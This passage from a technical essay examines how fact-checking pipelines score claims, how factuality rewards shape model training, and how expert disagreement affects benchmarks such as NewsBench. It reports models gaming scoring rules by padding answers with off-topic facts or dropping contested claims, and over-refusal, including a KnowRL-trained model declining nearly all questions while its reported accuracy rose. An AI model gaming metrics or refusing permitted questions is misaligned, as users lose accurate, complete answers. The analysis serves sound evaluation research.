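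The calculation for note A shows how this can happen, because it does not depend on whether the note was accurate. If A had correctly reported that a court found no evidence of election fraud, and the losing side's supporters had all rated it unhelpful, the algorithm would still have rejected it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and found that X systematically under-moderates polarising content, including posts about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They attribute the pattern to the requirement for cross-party support itself.

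Organised groups can exploit the requirement too. One note refuted an unsupported story that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine and reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The account that had spread the story then asked its 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note down. The note lost its status about a day later, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes*. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other ratings may have contributed.

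Both sides can also approve of a false claim when they share the same mistake. Before Marshall and Warren's work on stomach ulcers, conservatives and liberals would probably have been equally happy with a note attributing ulcers to stress. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to represent by how many people hold them. This is a fair way to represent values, but on a factual question it would include a falsehood among the positions if enough people believed it.

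Stray and colleagues reply to this objection that a verdict has to be trusted to be useful. They take the idea from the theory of mediation, in which a mediator stays neutral so that both parties keep listening. An accurate verdict from a source that half the public rejects may reach only those who already agreed with it. Professional fact-checkers face this problem. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans considered them biased, with Republicans much more likely to think so.

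Stray and colleagues add that approval should favour accuracy to some extent, because people will notice and reject misleading arguments from the other side. They present this as a hypothesis for future tests. It is plausible when readers know the subject, but much less so for a technical claim that few of them can check.

There is some evidence that bridging selects accurate notes. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But that figure covers only notes that were shown to readers, and the main objection is that some accurate notes never appear. A system can publish highly accurate notes and still leave the most divisive falsehoods unanswered.

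The evidence that bridging changes how people behave is weaker. Bertani and colleagues compared notes and contributors before and after X dropped majority rule. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, but a larger share of their interactions were negative. Ten independent evaluators rated a sample of the later notes more helpful on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. X was gaining contributors during the same months, so the new algorithm may not have caused the change.

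A different publishing rule could recover some of the missing coverage while still requiring support from both sides. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already published, judged on eight measures that cover both camps. In a replay of 857,256 notes, adding this rule to X's own would have published 39% more of them. Ordinary users who saw the added notes at random rated them about as helpful as those that only X's system published. But the rule also made it easier for manipulators to get notes published. Five established accounts could succeed with 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0%. The rule also would not help publish an accurate note that one camp rejects outright.

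The trust argument is a good reason to consider how a verdict reads to people who dislike it, but not to let them change the verdict. A pipeline can settle the factual verdict on the evidence, then use readers' approval to choose the wording. For the claim that vaccines cause autism, it could draft several explanations of why the claim is false, test them with both trusting and sceptical parents, and publish the one that does best with both groups. Every draft would have to state the verdict and describe the large studies that found no link, because otherwise the winning draft might be the one that left out what the sceptics least wanted to read.

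## Turning claim verdicts into a score or a training reward

A benchmark or training run needs a single score for a whole answer, so pipeline designers have to choose how much each verdict counts. This choice barely matters for an answer containing only settled facts, but it matters much more when some claims are contested or evaluative. A model trained on the score will adapt to whatever the scoring rule rewards.

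### One answer under four rules

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a minimum wage rise with 20 claims. A fact-checking pipeline labels 14 supported, 1 refuted, 3 contested and 2 evaluative. The chatbot then deletes the contested and evaluative claims, so 14 of the remaining 15 are supported.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Score after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims count, and only support earns credit | 14/20 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
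| Only settled claims count | 14/15 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unresolved claims pass | 19/20 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Contested claims earn half credit, and evaluations don't count | 15.5/18 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The shorter answer no longer mentions whether the rise led to job losses, which may be what the reader wanted to know. Two of the rules still give it a higher score. Each rule takes an average, so removing any claim that earns less than the average raises the score. Half credit therefore discourages removing a contested claim only when the answer's other claims average less than 0.5.

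If only settled claims count, the deletion doesn't change the score, but the chatbot also loses no points for stating flatly that the rise caused job losses. Counting unresolved claims as passes is the only rule here that penalises the deletion, but it also rewards padding, since twenty more opinions would raise the original answer's score from 0.95 to 0.98.

*FactBench* (2024), a test set built from real chatbot conversations, uses half weights to choose prompts that provoke errors. Its hallucination score, where lower is better, is

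$$H = \frac{\text{unsupported} + 0.5 \times \text{undecidable}}{\sqrt{\text{verifiable claims}}}.$$

The square root keeps many correct claims from masking the errors in a long answer. If the five unsettled claims in the wage answer all count as undecidable, $H$ is 0.78. Deleting them lowers $H$ to 0.26.

*FactBench* compares models by plain precision, which counts undecidable claims against a model as well as unsupported ones. The largest Llama 3.1 model made the smallest share of unsupported claims but the largest share of undecidable ones, mainly because it used words such as "solid" and "well-known". On the hardest prompts it scored 68.6%, below the 70.1% of a Llama model about a sixth of its size.

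Plain precision also leaves out questions that a model declines to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost 10% of the hardest prompts, and the researchers judged a quarter of its refusals unjustified. In one case it treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccine doses as a request for medical advice.

### What VeriScore's target number does

VeriScore discourages very short answers by combining precision with a form of recall. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $C$ the number of extracted claims and $K$ a target number of supported claims. Then

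$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers to each type of question. $K$ ranges from 11 for prompts that ChatGPT users shared to 32 for LongFact. For answers that do not exceed the target, the formula simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$.

The table uses a target of 21, the value for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It assumes that VeriScore drops the two evaluations and labels the three contested claims unsupported.

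| Answer | Supported | Extracted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wage answer | 14 | 18 | 0.72 |
| Contested claims deleted | 14 | 15 | 0.78 |
| Contested claims deleted and seven safe facts added | 21 | 22 | 0.98 |
| Short answer with no errors | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Long answer, half of it unsupported | 21 | 42 | 0.67 |

The long answer with 21 unsupported claims scores higher than the short one with none. Below the target, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its probability of being supported exceeds half the current score. Adding guesses that are only 30% likely to be supported would therefore raise the seven-claim answer's expected score. A contested claim still lowers the score if the judge recognises the dispute, so the best strategy is to replace disputed claims with safe facts, such as the history of the minimum wage.

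Answer length can change a model's VeriScore considerably. The later of two GPT-3.5 versions wrote about 9 sentences per answer instead of 16, and its average score was 43.5 compared with 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to lower recall and consider it debatable whether longer answers should always score higher. The target also depends on which other models are in the test, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing those models could move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

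Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that models' behaviour cannot show how many facts a good answer needs, because that depends on the question and how much detail it calls for. They instead retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them and measure how many of those facts the answer covers. This measure does not penalise an answer for being short if it covers the list.

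### Weighting claims by importance

An error in the main answer usually does more harm than an error in an aside, but simple precision counts them equally. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much this equal weighting hides. They collected 6,733 questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and then had it falsify or remove the most important piece of information in each answer. In one altered answer, Geronimo was a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

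For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key information lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When the researchers counted only claims that a model had labelled "vital", precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Removing the key information barely changed either precision measure, so precision can't detect the omission even when it counts only vital claims. However, a measure of how many vital facts the answer covered fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

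Importance weighting worked less well on open-ended questions. The model labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, and falsifying the key information lowered precision on the vital claims by only seven points. Wanner and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a person's job matters more in a biography than their birthplace, and they leave open where weights should come from. Choosing weights is harder for disputed subjects, because opposing groups would choose different ones. A designer should publish the weights and test whether other reasonable weights change the result.

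Automated checkers are also less reliable on the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues divided the claims in their Japanese test set into those that directly answer the question and supplementary ones. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a direct answer says whether there is a charge, while a supplementary claim might mention hospital fees. When given the text of the relevant page, all six models verified direct answers less accurately than supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for three models.

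Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but verified only 67.0% of direct answers correctly, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. Supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so the overall figure mostly reflects accuracy on them. Giving direct answers more weight corrects this, but it also makes the score depend more on verdicts that the checker is more likely to get wrong. Only about a quarter of the claims are direct answers, so a pipeline could feasibly send them to a stronger model or a person.

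Weighting can also increase the gain from omitting a contested claim. Suppose one of the three contested claims in the wage answer directly answers the question and counts five times as much as any other claim. If only supported claims earn credit, deleting the unsettled claims raises the score from 14/24, or 0.58, to 0.93. The designer therefore has to weight omitted claims as well as included ones.

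Jafari and colleagues do this by having a language model rate each fact on their list for its relevance to the question and its centrality to the topic. If $w_k$ is the combined rating of fact $k$, then

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{sum of } w_k \text{ over the facts covered}}{\text{sum of } w_k \text{ over all the facts listed}}.$$

Suppose the list for the wage question gives a weight of 1 to the fact that economists disagree about job losses, 0.5 to the $17 rate and 0.25 to the council vote. An answer that includes the other two facts but omits the disagreement has a recall of 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, however accurate it is. This works only if the list states that economists disagree. If the extractor instead copies one finding from each of two conflicting studies, the list will contain both "the rise cost jobs" and "the rise cost no jobs", and an answer will have to assert both to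 get perfect recall.

### What models learn from a factuality reward

Chen and colleagues, who turned VeriScore into a reward, give an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $C$ the reward

$$\frac{S}{C+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J.$$

The first term is a version of precision that slightly favours answers with more claims. The second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

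With only the first term, precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the judge used for evaluation preferred the new answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding the term for detail raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model called him an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law. Replacing the term for detail with the judge's preference raised the preference rate to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%.

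Their main model uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$. With these settings, dropping the three contested claims from the wage answer raises the first term from 14/19 to 14/16, a gain of 0.14. The judge's preference adds only 0.1, so the total reward would rise even if the model lost that preference by deleting the claims.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya and colleagues, October 2026) found little benefit from factuality training when all the methods were compared on the same tests. The study trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five published methods. None clearly improved on the untrained model, apart from one small gain in biographies and one misleadingly high precision score. That score was for FAITH, which had the highest precision on biographies. Its training on short answers had cut the average biography from 274 words to three, with an average of only 0.4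 supported claims.

Off-topic facts were also common, appearing in about two fifths of the long answers from each method that still wrote at length. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The untrained model's precision fell by similar amounts, so training did not create the habit of adding off-topic facts. But the reward modelled on that of Chen and colleagues rose with the number of such claims.

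KnowRL, another of the five methods, uses a reward that can favour refusal. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $3p - 1$ points on average, so the model should decline unless it is more than two thirds sure. In four training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. In a fifth run, which followed the published recipe more closely, it refused only about 0.2%, so the learning rate and the preparatory training mattered as well as the reward.

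The released KnowRL model refuses most questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, its refusals rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure excludes refusals.

These results do not refute the original papers, because the reproduction trained each method only once and gave the method of Chen and colleagues only about a tenth of its published training. But an audit of 300 claims points to a problem that longer training would not fix. Where two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on those verdicts will often lose points for claims the evidence supports.

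An all-or-nothing reward encourages caution even more. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives an answer 1 point if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise, and discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Under this reward, the wage answer would score 0 until the chatbot removed all six unsupported claims, including the three contested ones.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, try to make a model more selective without teaching it to refuse. Their method, calibration-aware generation, has four steps:

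1. A model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step gets the label "reliable" if enough of them have support.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so that it learns to judge its own steps and answer accordingly.

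The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average VeriScore on five benchmarks from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with 68.0 for training on a VeriScore reward. A method that taught the same model to abstain lowered the score to 24.2. Both the training labels and the test scores came from VeriScore, so some of the gain may reflect learning what scores well on VeriScore.

The final answers of three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by at most 13%. The reliability labels directly affected answer length, which grew when Luo and colleagues switched unreliable labels to reliable and shrank when they did the opposite. Shortening an answer is useful when the omitted material is false. But a step that correctly describes a dispute can also be labeled unreliable if the pipeline extracts each side's position as a bare fact.

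There is therefore direct evidence that factuality training can shorten answers and increase refusals, and Luo and colleagues' method deliberately teaches models to soften doubtful statements. These experiments do not show whether trained models avoid contested subjects, because they tested biographies, trivia and general questions without comparing disputed subjects with settled ones. The nearest test was TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. In the reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method, the share of these questions the model declined rose from 11% to 37%, but it was already 36.5% before reinforcement learning began, so the reward did not cause the increase. That models will avoid disputed subjects is a prediction from the scoring rules. A builder can test it by asking a model the same disputed questions before and after training, then counting the disputes it reports,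 hedges or omits.

### Giving credit for reporting a dispute

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate total for each verdict: 14 supported, 1 refuted, 3 contested and 2 evaluative. Anyone comparing two versions of the answer can then see that the contested claims have disappeared. Jafari and colleagues report contradicted claims separately from those that merely lack support. But most reinforcement learning needs a single number, so a designer still has to decide how to combine the totals.

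A training reward can treat an accurate report of a dispute as a supported claim. "Economists disagree about whether the rise cost jobs" is a factual claim, and research on both sides supports it. The table compares three versions of the wage answer, leaving out the two evaluations. Each row keeps the rules in the rows above it unless it replaces them.

| Rule | States one side of each dispute as fact | Omits the disputes | Reports the disputes accurately |
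|---|---|---|---|
| Contested claims earn nothing, however the answer words them | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| An accurate report of a dispute earns full credit | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Each contested claim stated as settled also loses a point | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Each omitted dispute also counts as a claim that earned nothing | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

With full credit, the accurate report scores only 0.01 higher than omission. A penalty for false certainty lowers the score for taking a side but does not widen that gap. Omission remains safe, so a model that is unsure how to describe a dispute has even more reason to leave it out. Counting omissions gives a clear advantage to the answer that reports the disputes.

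To count omissions, the designer needs a list of the disputes that matter to each question, written before anyone sees the answer. This is practical for a fixed set of training questions, and people can review the list. The extractor must also preserve hedges and attributions, or the score will penalize careful answers as if they were overconfident.

A model that gets credit for reporting disputes could learn to write "experts disagree" about everything. The pipeline should therefore count a false report of a dispute as a refuted claim. "Experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" would then lose credit, as a wrong date does. The judge has to find evidence of a real dispute before it awards the credit, and people who know the subject should review a sample of its decisions.

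## Testing a pipeline when human experts disagree

Having experts review a judge model's decisions works well if the experts would agree with one another. On contested claims they often don't, and comparing the decisions with a single "correct" answer is then a poor way to measure how good the judge is.

### What a score against a gold label hides

Suppose two judge models are tested on the same 100 claims. Any competent expert would give the same verdict on 80 of them. On the other 20, experts split evenly, so the gold label depends on which expert set it.

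| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 80 clear claims | 80 | 70 |
| Matches on the 20 contested claims | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Judge A made no mistake that all experts would recognise. Judge B got ten clear claims wrong but made up the lost points by matching the label-setter's opinions on the contested ones. A second human expert would also score about 90%, so a model that scored 97% would probably have learned the label-setter's habits.

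Rules for merging annotators' verdicts can hide which claims are contested. In the Japanese test set built by Niwa and colleagues, a claim gets the gold label "unclear" only if all three annotators chose it. If two found the claim unclear and the third found it supported, the gold label is "supported".

For numerical ratings, there is a formula for how far human disagreement limits a test. A model's correlation with people's average rating cannot be expected to exceed

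$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

where reliability, from 0 to 1, measures how closely a fresh set of ratings would reproduce the first. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) predicts how safe streets look to people, and its limit was 0.74. Even a model that knew the population's true average for every street would score no higher. Collecting more ratings per street raises the limit, but it always describes agreement with the population that supplied the raters.

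Comparisons between a judge model and human raters can also give the model an unfair advantage. Researchers usually compare the model with the median of all the human ratings, but compare the humans with one another. The median is steadier than any single person's rating, so the model gets an easier target. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three tests in which models grade programmers' work. They held out each human in turn and compared that person with the median of the rest. On this fairer comparison, the best model from each original study did worse than a held-out human overall.

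On some contested items, the models still seemed to beat the humans, but when the researchers put a human in the model's place, that person could seem to beat the others too. Items count as contested when the panel's own ratings diverge, so choosing them lowers the panel's agreement but not an outsider's. Anyone who reports that a model outperforms experts on hard cases should first test a human in the model's place.

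### How NewsBench uses its experts

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots answer 3,135 prompts about politics, a third of them on current events. The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds expert-led evaluations of AI systems.

Their experts form two tiers. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders in the first tier define the standards and settle difficult cases. Specialists in the second tier, such as a political economist at a think tank, apply the standards. Second-tier specialists with fact-checking experience also led the writing of the standard for checking claims. In the final tests, at least two specialists label each item, and if they disagree, a first-tier expert decides the label.

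A rater sees the prompt, the chatbot's full answer and the date of the answer, so that the rater can judge each claim by what people could have known then. The rater looks for evidence and labels a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicts it. The rater labels every other claim "true", including ambiguous claims and claims on which people legitimately disagree.

Experts agreed much less about truth than about anything else they judged. These are the figures for the held-out test sets, which the team kept apart while developing its judge models:

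| What the experts judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 |

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the same team's companion paper on method, gives a target of at least 0.67.

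An alpha of 0.39 does not mean that the experts agreed on only 39% of claims. Alpha compares the disagreement that raters show, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The experts gave the same label to roughly four in five claims. About a fifth of the test claims were false, so two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would disagree on 32% of claims. An alpha of 0.39 means that the experts disagreed about 0.61 times as often, or on about 20% of claims. The two annotators who audited claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed at a similar rate, on 78% to 84% of labels depending on the question.

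### Strictness more than facts

NewsBench's raters also recorded their reasoning, and Wilde and colleagues used it to trace most of the disagreements to how strictly the experts applied the standard. Fewer came from different views of the facts. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same speeches and disagree about whether they add up to "most". One might want statements from 97 of the 193 member states, while the other might accept declarations by a few large regional groups.

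The two-label rule does not remove this problem, because raters who must mark ambiguous claims "true" still have to decide whether a claim is ambiguous or plainly wrong.

The same difficulty arose in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), where a non-expert and a professional annotation team read abstracts and judged whether scientific questions had been resolved. Their agreement was only 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, which is interpreted much like alpha. The study attributes this partly to differences in how sceptically they read the phrase "substantially resolved". Two leading language models reached 0.60 with each other, but that may only mean that they share a threshold for calling a question resolved.

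An automated checker can agree with people about as often on subjective claims as on objective ones. *Peerify* (2026) checks claims that reviewers make about scientific papers. Its automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.5% of objective claims and 90.1% of subjective ones, and the remaining disagreements were about what counts as partial support.

This may explain why NewsBench's experts agreed more on neutrality. They followed a flowchart that sorts prompts by type and applies named rules, with examples of answers that pass and fail. More precise instructions can also raise agreement on other questions. For the type of source, alpha on the validation set rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the team refined its guidelines. A rule that "most" means more than half of all states, counted individually, would probably raise agreement on the UN claim, but the rule would still be a convention,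 and a different convention could reverse the verdict.

### NewsBench's judge models

Wilde and colleagues built separate judge models for each task and compared them with the experts' final labels, using macro-F1.

| Task | Judge's macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.85 |
| Direction of lean | 0.73 |
| Truth of a claim | 0.69 |

The truth judge, which combines GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, rejects too many claims. The published averages imply that the experts agreed with only about half of its "false" verdicts on the test set.

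Overall, the judge matched the final label on 74% of claims. A typical expert would match about 90%, but this comparison favors the expert, who helped set the labels. If two experts agree on 80% of claims, both match the final label on those. On the other 20%, the senior expert sides with one of them, so each matches on another 10% of claims on average. A fairer benchmark is the 80% rate at which experts agree with each other, and the judge is much closer to that.

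The experts' labels also contained mistakes. A first-tier fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim had an identifiable problem. One answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Including the claims that both the judge and the experts had marked false, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

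That figure is too favorable to the judge. NewsBench counts ambiguous claims as true, so rejecting one is a wrong verdict even if the rejection is "defensible". The review also looked only at claims the judge had rejected, so it didn't cover false claims that the judge accepted.

### Results for four chatbots

The team ran all four models with web search in May 2026.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
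|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | 82.2% | 83.0% | 74.8% | 70.1% |
| False claims in an average answer | 4.30% | 3.07% | 0.85% | 3.62% |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 41.1% | 24.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% |
| Claims per answer | 17.0 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 19.0 |
| Source quality, out of 100 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Lean, where an answer fails neutrality | 12.7 left to 1 right | 4.9 left to 1 right | 15.5 left to 1 right | 4.2 right to 1 left |

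Claude's error rate depends on whether we count claims or answers. Only about one claim in 23 was false, but two answers in five contained at least one false claim because each answer contained 17 claims. If errors fell at random, 53% of answers would contain at least one ($1-(1-0.043)^{17}$). The actual share is lower, which suggests that false claims cluster in the same answers. Grok had a lower rate of false claims than Claude but slightly more answers with an error, because its answers contained more claims.

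Counting whole answers also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejected 2% of true claims would fail 29% of flawless answers with 17 claims each. The 1.8-point gap between Claude and Grok is therefore too small to mean much. GPT-5.5's lead is far larger, but GPT-5.5 is also part of the judge, and a model may miss errors that it would make itself. A second judge from another company would help show whether this inflates GPT-5.5's lead.

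The lean ratios count only answers that failed the neutrality test and leaned clearly to one side of American politics, so they don't show how often a model leans. GPT-5.5 failed the test on 25.2% of prompts and Gemini on 17.0%, but some of those failures had no clear direction. Experts' agreement on direction was 0.65, just short of the team's target.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in older test sets

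Even test sets that seem to contain settled facts have many doubtful labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 items from 14 such test sets, each pairing a statement with a document that may or may not support it. Four language models judged every item. Where at least one model disagreed with the test set's label, three further checks by models screened the disagreeing model's reasoning, and people inspected the 344 items that remained.

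For each item, two annotators judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. Using both judgments makes it possible to tell errors in the model's reasoning from ambiguity in the item.

| Annotators' answers | Conclusion | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the reasoning correct and nothing debatable | The gold label is wrong | 117 (6.7%) |
| Both find the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable | The model is wrong | 68 (3.9%) |
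| Anything else | The item is ambiguous | 159 (9.1%) |

The annotators' first answers matched on only 52.4% of the items, so they went back over many of them to rule out slips.

Missing context caused 38% of the ambiguous cases, for example when a document gave only part of a person's name and the statement gave the full name. Vague or ambiguous language caused another 30%. In 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, for example that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Most of the rest depended on whether a rounded number counts as a match, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3.

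When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels in the data and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model built for verification, fell from second to fifth of nine models. On the ambiguous items alone, the small Llama 3.1 8B outscored OpenAI's much stronger o1. This is weak evidence about either model's ability, since the items were selected partly because capable models gave answers that differed from their labels.

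The two faults together affected about 16% of the items, but that figure can't be applied to the original test sets, because Seo and colleagues had already discarded about 42% of the statements as too vague to verify, and people saw only the items that the models flagged.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran a range of systems on four test sets and sampled 40 of the systems' errors. In 38% of the sample, the gold label looked wrong or the right label was debatable. For example, an abstract might say that a protein "modulates" inflammation when the claim says it "regulates" it. The sample is small, and both annotators were Claude models, which agreed on only 72% of the cases. Usmanova and colleagues suggest treating differences of less than about five points as label noise, which is a sensible rule of thumb until someone measures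 the noise with human experts.

They also found that systems predict "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC, where most claims have that label. Several systems never used the label for conflicting evidence. This omission barely lowers overall accuracy because the label is rare, so a test should report results for each label.

### Labels that experts can revise

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) treat gold labels as provisional. They study deep research reports, the long technical surveys that language models write after many searches. Checking one claim in such a report can take hours.

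The researchers recruited doctoral students to check reports on questions from their own specialities. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims to be checked, and 120 of the 143 contained planted errors. Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Someone who marked every hidden claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%, so the students must have accepted many of the errors.

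Huang and colleagues then used a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. A verification model checks each claim.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning on file and changes the label if the new case is stronger.
4. The model receives its score against the revised labels.

With the students as auditors and a stronger model in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, the model's correct verdicts led the students to fix their own on 22.4% of the claims, while its wrong verdicts misled them on 2.8%. The students fixed none of the errors they shared with the model, which suggests that rechecking the claims did little by itself.

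The procedure also uncovered faults in an older test set, SciFact. Its answer key listed as correct the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The cited study had found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease, but other research ties a rare variant to higher risk.

This is good evidence that experts catch more errors when they can examine a model's case. It does not show that audits can settle disputes, because every hidden claim had a known answer. Repeated revision could also shift the labels towards the verification models' tendencies. Huang and colleagues therefore save each version of the benchmark and plan a new expert audit whenever changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

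### A procedure for testing on contested claims

A designer can combine these methods in one test.

1. **Record the reasons.** Each rater gives a verdict, the evidence for it and the word or standard that decided the matter. Matching verdicts can hide different reasons. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators chose the same main label for 94.4% of items, but when both found the evidence insufficient, they agreed on the exact reason only 54.9% of the time.
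2. **Separate ambiguity from error.** Raters say whether the claim is debatable as well as whether it is true, and they may tick more than one verdict if several are reasonable. A rater who misread a page can then correct the mistake, while a rater who reads "most" more strictly has nothing to correct.
3. **Keep the disagreement.** The test set stores every rater's verdict, from which anyone can compute soft labels, alongside any final label.
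4. **Report contested claims apart.** The test gives one score for clear claims and another for contested ones, each next to the score of a held-out human. One group of raters sorts the claims and a different group supplies the verdicts for scoring, which avoids the false advantage that He and colleagues found.
5. **Have experts of differing views adjudicate.** They first work separately, then read one another's evidence. If they still disagree, the claim stays contested and the test set records how each of them voted.

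The second step can change which judge model a designer picks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, had five commercial models rate how toxic online comments were. The judge they chose by its agreement with single gold labels performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable ratings. People forced to pick one answer may resolve a doubtful case differently from a model, even when both see the same range of reasonable answers.

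On the contested claims, a judge should also get credit for identifying the dispute. For the UN claim, its output could include the number of governments that have criticised the Council and a note that the verdict depends on the meaning of "most". A verdict of "true" alone would match NewsBench's label but give the reader less information.

### Whether adjudication only moves the dispute

Critics can object that somebody has to choose the experts. If a different panel would have set different labels, adjudication has only moved the dispute from the claims to the choice of experts. A judge model built on those labels then reproduces the panel's opinions in every verdict.

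Evidence from Forum AI supports part of this objection. Goldfarb and colleagues recruit panels with varied backgrounds, but they acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that an equally qualified panel might set different labels. They also found that a panel's guidance strongly shapes a judge. A judge built with Claude using that guidance agreed with the experts on which sources were problematic with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 for a judge that Claude built from a brief task description.

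One of NewsBench's standards gives Al Jazeera, which is based in Qatar, as an example of a state-controlled outlet, but classes the BBC as state-funded and independent. A panel of journalists recruited in Doha might disagree with these classifications. High agreement within the original panel cannot rule this out, and the same is true of agreement among human fact-checkers.

The objection is much weaker for plain errors. Adjudication removes them as long as the panel looks at the evidence, whatever its members' politics. For example, if some restrictions on Iran's missile programme remain, any competent panel should reject the claim that all have expired.

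A designer can measure how much the choice of experts matters by having two organisations with different outlooks each recruit a panel to label the same sample of claims. The choice between these two panels matters only where their labels differ, and for those claims the designer can publish both labels and score the judge against each. If the judge matches one panel on 85% of the disputed claims and the other on 15%, it favours the first panel's views, and a single adjudicated label would have hidden this.

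The panels should work independently. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that annotators working slightly outside their own field often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Escalating a dispute to a larger group also hides disagreement if only the final label is recorded. When the larger group cannot agree, Forum AI's process ends in a majority vote, so a 6–5 split produces the same label as a unanimous decision.

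Running two panels costs more, but the second only needs to label a sample. Hiding claims with known answers among the rest, as in *DeepFact*, can show whether either panel was careless. If both panels do well on those claims but disagree on others, the disagreement probably comes from their standards or values.

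## Measuring the effect on political neutrality

Differences between panels can bias a pipeline's verdicts towards one party, as can training data, search results and the choice of claims. Before measuring this bias, a designer has to decide what it would mean to treat two parties equally. There are three common standards for equal treatment, and each is incomplete.

| Standard | What it requires | What it misses |
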